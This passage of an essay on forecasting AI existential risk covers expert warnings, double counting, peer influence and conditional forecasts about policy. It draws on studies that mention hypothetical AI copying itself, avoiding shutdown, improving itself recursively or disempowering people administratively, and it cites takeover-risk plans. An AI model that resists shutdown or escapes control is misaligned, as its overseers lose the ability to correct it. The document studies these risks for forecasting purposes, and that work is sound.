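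There is some evidence that AI has become a bigger political issue, mostly in the form of local anger about data centres. Navigator Research also found that more Americans want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though it still ranks behind inflation and the economy. The forecaster who puts the risk at 14% without effective regulation and 8% with it, and gives such regulation a 70% chance, might raise that chance to 72% on this evidence. Her overall forecast would then fall from 9.8% to about 9.7%.

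### What Covid suggests about alarm

Even when an issue reaches the top of the political agenda, the resulting action may not last or may address the wrong problem. Covid is a useful test because almost everyone noticed it and it upended daily life for years. If alarm reliably led to preparation, it should have done so then.

Biosecurity experts expected a burst of spending and planned carefully for it, but it never came. According to Ord, they had tried to ensure that new programmes would cover many kinds of pandemic and that nobody could divert the money once memories faded.

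Governments and companies responded strongly to Covid itself. Experts had expected a vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but several vaccines were ready within one year. Governments did much less about the next pandemic. Ord points out that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continues much as before.

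If people respond to AI in the same way, they will deal well with harms they can already see and poorly with worse ones that haven't happened. That would do little to reduce existential risk, because nobody could develop a remedy after human extinction. The pattern also fits the polls, in which people worry most about hacking and jobs.

One pandemic is a small sample, and voters' concern about AI may last longer because the pandemic faded, while AI will probably keep spreading into people's work and lives. Ord's evidence is therefore a better reason to discount a month of alarm than to assume that alarm will never have any effect. Laws with permanent staff and protected budgets should count for more than speeches, since they can outlast the public's interest.

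### Two ways to read an expert warning

Experts may know things about the danger that a forecaster doesn't, so their warning can raise her forecast if she takes it as testimony that the danger is real. The same warning can lower her forecast if she sees it as a step towards action, like the participant in the 2023 study who halved an estimate of 60%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger from AI is high. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if the danger is high and 3% if it is low, so her forecast is 9.6%. Then a group of leading experts signs a public warning. She thinks they were 1.5 times as likely to sign if the danger is high as if it is low, which raises her probability of high danger from 30% to 39%. She also thinks the warning makes good laws more likely, which cuts the risk by a tenth whether the danger is high or low. How her forecast should change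 depends on which of these two effects her original forecast already included.

| What is new to her | Forecast after the warning |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9.6% |
| Only the experts' views | 11.6% |
| Only the effect on laws | 8.6% |
| Both | 10.4% |

Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore read the same warning and correctly revise their risk forecasts in opposite directions. Someone who has followed the experts for years might be surprised only that politicians are listening, and lower their forecast, while someone who assumed that governments would act eventually might be surprised by how worried the experts are, and raise it.

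### When a warning is evidence of danger

A warning is good evidence of danger if the people who give it are well placed to judge and would have been less likely to give it if the danger were low. An open letter may not meet the second condition, because its organisers collect the names of people who agree with it, and a field with thousands of researchers may contain several hundred worried ones whether or not the technology is dangerous. The number of signatures therefore matters less than who signed and whether anyone expected them to.

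The extinction statement of May 2023 carried weight because its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had only recently begun to speak publicly about their fears, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement was a single sentence and gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed it in good conscience. It was a good reason to stop treating the risk as absurd, but it gave little help in choosing between forecasts of 5% and 20%.

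In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and that September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Staff and executives at AI companies can see models that the public can't, so their warnings might contain evidence that nobody else has. Their motives are harder to judge. A slowdown would cost them money, which makes their calls for one more credible. But a leading company would lose less from a slowdown that applied to all its rivals, and warning that its products are powerful also helps advertise them.

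Amodei had signed the 2023 statement, so it was already known before 2026 that he took the danger seriously. The new information was that he wanted the industry to slow down, which is mainly evidence about the response to the danger. His essay would also be evidence of greater danger if something in Anthropic's latest models had changed his mind. A forecaster can look for specific observations in such an essay and give them more weight than its general alarm.

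That distinction matters particularly to skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics in the 2023 study were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments for AI risk, but would revise their estimates if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in real systems. They should hardly change their estimates because a famous scientist endorses a familiar argument, but they might if an engineer describes what a model did last month.

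### When a warning is a step towards action

A warning lowers the risk if it reaches people who can reduce the danger, persuades them to do more than they otherwise would have, and points them towards measures that work. Hinton's remarks to members of Congress meet the first condition better than an interview would. Anyone who had known his opinion since 2023 had little reason to become more worried when he repeated it to legislators. The forecaster should instead ask whether previously undecided legislators now support a bill, and whether that bill addresses loss of control.

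Warnings can also provoke opposition. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the ABC poll 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If opinion follows party lines, the two parties may find it harder to agree on a law. Experts may also lose credibility if years pass without the catastrophe they warned of, even if they never claimed it would come soon. A forecaster who lowers her estimate because people are listening now should allow for the chance that they will listen less later, perhaps when the danger is greatest.

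### Counting one warning several times

A prominent warning appears in newspapers, changes how people answer polls, and then appears in politicians' speeches. A forecaster who revises her estimate each time is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

In the example, the experts' views alone raised the forecast from 9.6% to 11.6%. Suppose the forecaster then sees a newspaper article, a poll and a senator's speech, all prompted by the experts' warning, and treats each as another equally strong sign of danger. Her probability of high danger rises to 68% and her forecast rises to 18.1%. If she instead cuts her estimate by a tenth each time, as though each were a separate step towards action, she ends at 6.3% when she should be at 8.6%.

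It was easy to make this mistake in the autumn of 2026. Company leaders warned about AI and called for a slowdown, lawmakers discussed what to do, and pollsters asked the public about extinction soon afterwards. Some respondents who said the risk was high were probably repeating what the leaders had said. The titles of the employees' letter and Amodei's essay share a phrase, which suggests that one influenced the other or that both came from the same discussions, so they should count as less than two independent warnings. The same applies to a long list of signatures from people who read the same papers and talk to one another.

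To avoid double counting, the forecaster can ask how likely each new event was, given that she already knew about the original warning. If the senator would have given the same speech whether the danger was high or low, the speech is no further evidence of danger. It may still be evidence that action is coming, because the forecaster might not have expected a senator to care. The same is often true of other events that echo a warning.

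### Whether researchers changed their estimates

Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so a survey of the whole field better shows what researchers think. AI Impacts, a research group, invites researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences to take its surveys, whatever their views on risk. In the summer of 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, the median was again 5%.

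The typical researcher therefore does not seem to have become much more worried when Hinton and Bengio spoke out, or much less worried when the public began to pay attention. This may be because researchers already knew the arguments or found the signatories unconvincing. Some might also have raised their estimates because of the danger while others lowered theirs because of the response, as participants in the 2023 study did. The two surveys also reached different people, and most of those invited did not reply.

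Here too, the median is an insensitive measure, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. If a large group answers exactly 5%, the median can stay there while many others change their minds. The result is evidence against a large shift across the whole field, but it can't rule out a change of a point or two. It also can't show how researchers reacted to the US executive order, which came just after the second survey.

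### Learning from whether peers change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 study which events by 2030 would most change their estimates of the risk. For both the skeptics and the concerned experts, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk.

This can be entirely reasonable. Nobody can read every paper or test every model, and if several careful people who were calm about AI become alarmed, they have probably noticed something. But Rosenberg and colleagues also take the result as a sign that people's social and intellectual groups strongly predict what they believe. If members of a group mostly react to one another, a small piece of news can change all their views more than it should.

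Suppose two forecasters each revise their estimates by half of any change they see the other make. One reads a report that justifies raising her estimate by 2 points. The other sees her revision and raises his by 1 point. She takes this as fresh confirmation and adds another half point. He then adds a quarter point, and so on. She ends up 2.7 points higher, though the report justified only 2, and he ends up 1.3 points higher without having read it.

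The two forecasters could have prevented this by telling each other why they had changed their estimates. He could then have read the report that led her to raise hers and judged it himself, and she could have ignored his revision, knowing that he was only following her. The reasons matter just as much when estimates fall. A forecaster whose peers have all become more hopeful about regulation should first check whether they are reacting to a law she had already factored into her own forecast.

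## Forecasts conditional on policy

To bring out what a forecaster's overall estimate assumes about governments, someone can ask her for the probability of a particular policy, the risk if it comes about and the risk if it doesn't. These three numbers must average to her overall estimate, so any gap in her answers can be filled in from the rest. Writing C for an existential catastrophe, as before:

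P(C | no policy) = (P(C) − P(policy) × P(C | policy)) / P(no policy)

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of a licensing law at 40%, and the risk under that law at 11%. Then her risk without the law is (20 − 4.4) / 0.6 = 26%. If that looks too high to her, she has to change one of the other numbers. She could not have put the risk under the law at 60%, because that case alone would contribute 24 percentage points, more than the overall risk of 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues had to drop thirteen answers, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent in this way.

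### The AI Pathways workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried this kind of questioning at their AI Pathways workshop in spring 2023, with about 20 subject experts and Pro Forecasters. The participants started from four imagined versions of 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction, and looked for developments that would lead towards each. On average, five or six people answered each question. Metaculus published the medians and warned that they had only low to moderate resilience, meaning that a little more thought or evidence could change them.

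Participants estimated how likely some policies were if a certain event happened first. They gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used in training runs, but 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. They reasoned that a shock would win support for proposals that had seemed too extreme.

The definition of a moderate catastrophe accounts for some of that increase. To count, a disaster, or several within 30 days, had to lead a head of state, senior minister or national security adviser of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The condition therefore already included a political reaction. The threshold was also low, and participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, compared with 2% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity.

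Other questions asked how likely an outcome was with and without a policy.

| Policy | Chance of the policy by 2027 | Outcome | With the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on API use | 7% | AI agents improve themselves recursively | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and export controls on models | 5% | the same | 60% | 90% |
| Limits on computing power | 15% | More than ten leading developers in 2030 | 68% | 51% |

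The restrictions on APIs, the channels through which other programs send requests to a model, would stop an AI agent from calling its own model to rewrite the software that lets it act. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to release the weights of a language model above a certain level of power.

An unlikely policy changes a forecast very little. In the first row, the API restrictions have a 7% chance of being adopted, so they lower the overall probability of self-improvement by only 1.6 points (7% of 23). The first two rows also imply that a government that adopts the restrictions will probably adopt the export controls too, since the restrictions have a 7% chance and both policies together have a 5% chance.

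Metaculus published the 51% and the 68% without labels, but the 68% must be the figure with limits on computing power, because participants expected those limits to increase the number of leading developers slightly. They reasoned that the richest laboratories could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. More competitors might intensify the race, but the group thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh this.

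These figures seem to conflict with another of the workshop's forecasts. Asked how many developers would be at the forefront of transformative AI, participants gave a median of 4, with an upper quartile of 7. Yet they thought it slightly more likely than not that there would be more than ten in 2030, even without the limits. Different people may have answered the two questions, or participants may have had different dates in mind.

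At least one of the workshop's policy forecasts also looks too low. Participants gave a 15% chance that the US government would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order arguably did so within six months.

None of the published results gives the risk of extinction both with and without a policy. A forecaster using them would still have to estimate how much self-improving agents, or having many developers, would add to that risk.

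### Measuring what a question is worth

Organisers can easily spend two days on policies that would hardly change anyone's estimate of the main risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially shift that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and eleven concerned experts answered a shorter list more carefully, though each expert saw only a few questions.

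The researchers scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. Uncertainty about an event with probability x has a standard measure,

H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x)

which is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest at 50%. For a possible event E, the value of the question as a share of her uncertainty is

[H(P(C)) − P(E) × H(P(C | E)) − P(not E) × H(P(C | not E))] / H(P(C))

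Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks AI has a 35% chance of showing by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it did would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, close to the score of the best questions for the concerned experts in the 2023 study.

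The forecaster who puts the risk at 14% without effective regulation and 8% with it gives regulation a 70% chance. Learning whether it arrives would remove 1.3% of her uncertainty. If she had given it a 95% chance, learning this would remove only 0.3%, though the regulation would be just as effective. A low score can therefore mean that a policy does little or that the forecaster already expects it.

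Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored nine times as high, on average, as popular questions from forecasting websites. The answer to one popular question, about restrictions on computing power, would have removed only 0.13% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

Two of the interview questions dealt directly with how governments and societies respond. One was whether, by 2050, AI would cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and an expert panel would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, and their estimates of extinction risk would rise by a factor of 23 on average if it happened. This question had the highest score of any they answered, but much of that score was due to one forecaster's strong opinion.

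The other question was about a world in 2070 with heavy spending on computing power, experts who agree that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety. Five concerned experts gave this a 19% chance and would multiply their estimates by 4.2 on average if it happened. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by only 1.3. The question combines three conditions, so the answers don't show how much political neglect adds to the risk when the technical problem stays the same.

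Answering such questions may itself change a forecast. Several months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters assigned probabilities to all sixteen combinations of four events and saw the overall risk their answers implied. By then, two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news since the main survey or thinking through the scenarios could explain the increases. If thinking through the scenarios caused them, the earlier estimates had left out relevant considerations.

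### Policy questions in the 2023 study

The skeptics and concerned experts who debated AI risk in spring 2023 also answered conditional questions, including several about policy. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions, but about an hour on each of four, including one on AI regulation. Risk here means the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, as that study defined it, and all figures are medians.

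| Event by 2030 | Chance (skeptics) | Chance (concerned) | Concerned group's risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 3% | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| International safety body that includes the US and China | 15% | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
| AI regulation (one-hour question) | 50% | 36% | 18% | 27.8% |
| Policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser | 15% | 65% | 20% | 22.9% |
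| US rules that require testing before deployment | 10% | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| Public concern | 5% | 5% | 25% | 20.5% |

The skeptics' median risk stayed between 0.09% and 0.14% whatever happened on any of these questions. They already thought the risk was very small, so policy had little risk left to reduce.

The row on testing is the most relevant to how forecasters should react to new laws. The concerned experts gave US testing requirements an 80% chance of being adopted, and put the risk at 21% with or without them. The typical concerned expert would therefore have had no reason to lower a forecast when such a law passed. The skeptics gave the requirements only a 10% chance, but adoption would not have changed their median risk forecast either.

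Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, had published a list of twelve ideas for US policy in April 2023. Every concerned expert would have become less worried if the government adopted the policies in the question, but the group's median forecasts with and without adoption differ by only about three points. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether the policies were adopted would, on average, push the concerned experts and the skeptics further apart. The medians suggest that this is because the concerned experts gave adoption a 65% chance, so their forecasts already included much of its effect. If the skeptics were right that the chance was only 15%, the concerned experts should have been more worried, with their risk averaging 22.4% instead of 21%.

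Of the policies in the table, a pause lowered the forecast of risk the most, by almost 13 points. But the concerned group's median forecast of risk was higher if the answer to the question about public concern was yes. Both groups gave that answer only a 5% chance, so they must have had an unusual degree of concern in mind, and something alarming would probably have caused it.

### Why warning shots moved estimates in both directions

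Participants in the same study answered questions about warning shots, including "escalating" ones, in which AI systems kill large numbers of people in one incident and even more in another. They answered the question about escalating warning shots twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group's risk if it happens | If it doesn't | Skeptics' risk if it happens | If it doesn't |
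|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (ten minutes) | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 17% | 23.4% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

With more time, the concerned experts went from treating the deaths as a bad sign to treating them as a good one. This is probably because they already believed AI was dangerous and would learn little more about the danger from the deaths, while the reaction of governments and the public could make a large difference. Working out that reaction takes longer than seeing the deaths as evidence of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute later gave much the same explanation for the lower figure, saying that these participants mostly expected a warning shot to make people take the risk seriously.

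The skeptics interpreted the same deaths differently because they had expected AI to stay under control until 2030 and society to respond well to early harm. Two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first, would suggest that they had been wrong about both. Given an hour to think, they raised their estimate of the risk if the incidents happened to thirteen times their estimate if they did not.

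Members of the concerned group disagreed widely around their median of 17%. One put the risk after escalating warning shots at 90% and another put it at 6%. With eleven people in the group, a few different answers could have moved the median back above 23%. Participants were also torn about a finding that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. One did not know what the net effect would be, because the finding would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that advanced AI was closer.

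The experts in the Conditional Trees study gave the opposite answer about a different kind of warning shot, which the researchers called administrative disempowerment. This would happen if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of the following:

- froze assets for more than a year, affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP
- kept at least 5% of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election
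- restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months or longer
- limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months or longer
- legally barred more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year or longer

Five experts gave this a 37% chance on average, and it would multiply their estimates of extinction by 1.9. Multiplying the whole group's mean of 17% by the same factor gives about 32%. The superforecasters would multiply their estimates by 13 on average, but nearly all of that came from one person, whose estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The others would hardly change their estimates on average.

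In an online discussion of the study, a reader asked why a warning shot would raise the risk when it might also alert people to the danger. The institute replied first that the sample was tiny. It then suggested that this sort of warning shot might not provoke a useful reaction or might be especially hard to recover from, and that the few experts who happened to be asked might not have expected society to respond well.

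The wording of the question supports the second suggestion. Four of the five conditions require the harm to continue for at least three months, and two of those require a year. If a government restored people's bank accounts within a week, the incident would not count. Anyone who imagines the event must therefore also imagine that nobody stopped it quickly. A deadly accident counts however well people respond afterwards, so the concerned experts could imagine a strong reaction to escalating warning shots.

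To separate the danger from the effect of the response, researchers could ask forecasters about the same incident twice, once followed by an effective response and once by an ineffective one. The question about a million deaths covers only the case with an ineffective response.

### Estimates by level of political will

Greenblatt compares whole levels of effort rather than single laws. His estimates of takeover risk differ by 68 percentage points between Plan A, which has the most effort, and Plan E, which has almost none. That is more than five times the largest difference any policy made to the concerned experts' forecasts in 2023. Much of this gap is to be expected, because a plan covers everything that governments and companies do about the problem, while each question in the 2023 study added one event to whatever else participants expected. Takeover is also a broader outcome than the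 catastrophe in that study.

Plans D and E cover cases where safety efforts fall far short of regulation. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company works on safety with little company support and a limited share of its computing power. The team tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare to hand work over to them without disaster. Under Plan E, the most useful thing to do is build political will. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work to advance Plans C and D, which depend heavily on a company's staff and leaders.

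A forecaster who accepts these figures can revise her estimate by asking which plan a piece of news makes more likely. A law that requires companies to publish safety frameworks might move some probability from Plan E to Plan D. It would do much less to bring about Plan A, so it would not justify lowering her estimate by much of the 68 points.

### Why the gap is not the policy's effect

The difference between two conditional forecasts may overstate the effect of the policy. Metaculus came close to treating the difference as the policy's effect when it said that raising the chance of API restrictions could be a high-impact measure because self-improvement was 23 percentage points less likely with them. But a government willing to adopt those restrictions by 2027 would probably have taken other steps too, and some of the 23 points may be due to those.

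The gap has two parts. One is the change that the policy makes in the worlds that adopt it. The other is the difference in risk that would have existed between those worlds and the rest even if nobody had adopted it:

gap = effect of the policy where people adopt it + difference that was there anyway

The concerned experts put the risk at 18% with AI regulation and 27.8% without it, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. Nobody asked them what the risk would have been in the worlds with regulation if it had failed to pass, and how much regulation changes the risk depends on that answer.

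| Risk in the regulating worlds if regulation had failed | Effect of regulation | Difference that was there anyway | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | −14 points | +4.2 points | −9.8 points |
| 27.8% | −9.8 points | 0 | −9.8 points |
| 22% | −4 points | −5.8 points | −9.8 points |

The top row fits a world where governments regulate because AI has become frightening, as in the earlier example of rules that pass more often when the danger is high. The bottom row fits a world where the governments that regulate are also more competent in general and oversee more careful companies. A forecaster could have given exactly the same answers while believing either story, even though the two imply very different laws.

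The same uncertainty applies to testing requirements. The concerned experts' equal figures of 21% could mean that they thought testing was useless, or that they expected it to help but thought a government would require it only after bad news about AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues recognised this problem. They had asked for the probability of a catastrophe "conditional on" each event, which participants could read as a question about the event's effect or about everything they would infer from it. Participants' comments suggest that most read it the second way, so the researchers did not claim to know which policies participants thought were good. McCaslin and colleagues likewise did not limit their interviewees to causal connections.

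An ordinary conditional forecast is still the right one for some purposes, such as updating an overall estimate after a law has passed. The forecaster should then take into account everything she can infer from the law's passage. A legislator deciding whether to vote for the law needs to know its effect on the risk, because the vote won't change how dangerous AI already is.

### Asking for the effect

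A question about a policy's effect has to describe two worlds with the same history up to the decision. One way is to let an accident settle it:

> A bill that would require a licence to train the most capable AI models needs one more vote in the US Senate on 1 March 2028. The outcome depends only on whether one senator's flight lands in time. What is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the bill passes, and what is it if the bill fails?

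The delayed flight gives the forecaster no information about AI, so she has no reason to imagine a more dangerous technology or a wiser government in one case than in the other. The question also names a specific measure, because a skeptic might take "AI regulation" to mean paperwork while a concerned expert takes it to mean a halt. They would then seem to disagree about the same policy when they had different ones in mind.

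Asking for a forecast with "all else being equal" is more likely to mislead, because a forecaster might assume that AI progress continues at the same speed with or without the licence. Slowing progress may be one of the main ways a licence reduces the risk. The forecaster should hold everything equal only until the vote and allow anything after it to differ.

The organisers also need to ask for both numbers, because they can't work out one from the other as the 2023 study did. The formula at the start of this section applies only to ordinary conditional forecasts. In the earlier example of legislators who react to danger, the forecaster's overall risk was 9.0%. If a lottery decided whether the rules passed, the risk would be 7.4% with them and 11.8% without them. Weighting these by the 45% chance that the rules would pass gives 9.8%. The two totals differ without any error by the forecaster,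 because legislators in that example pass the rules mostly when they would do the most good.

A tied Senate is also a special case. The answers estimate the effect of a licence in a country evenly divided over it, and the same law might do more where it has broad support and regulators can count on money and staff. To cover both cases, the organisers would have to ask again about a bill that has a comfortable majority but fails because of a drafting error.

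Nobody can score the difference between the two conditional forecasts, because the bill will either pass or fail. But researchers can check whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would. Most of the questions in the 2023 study resolve in 2030. If the United States has required testing before deployment by then, the concerned experts' answers imply that the law should not have changed their median estimate.
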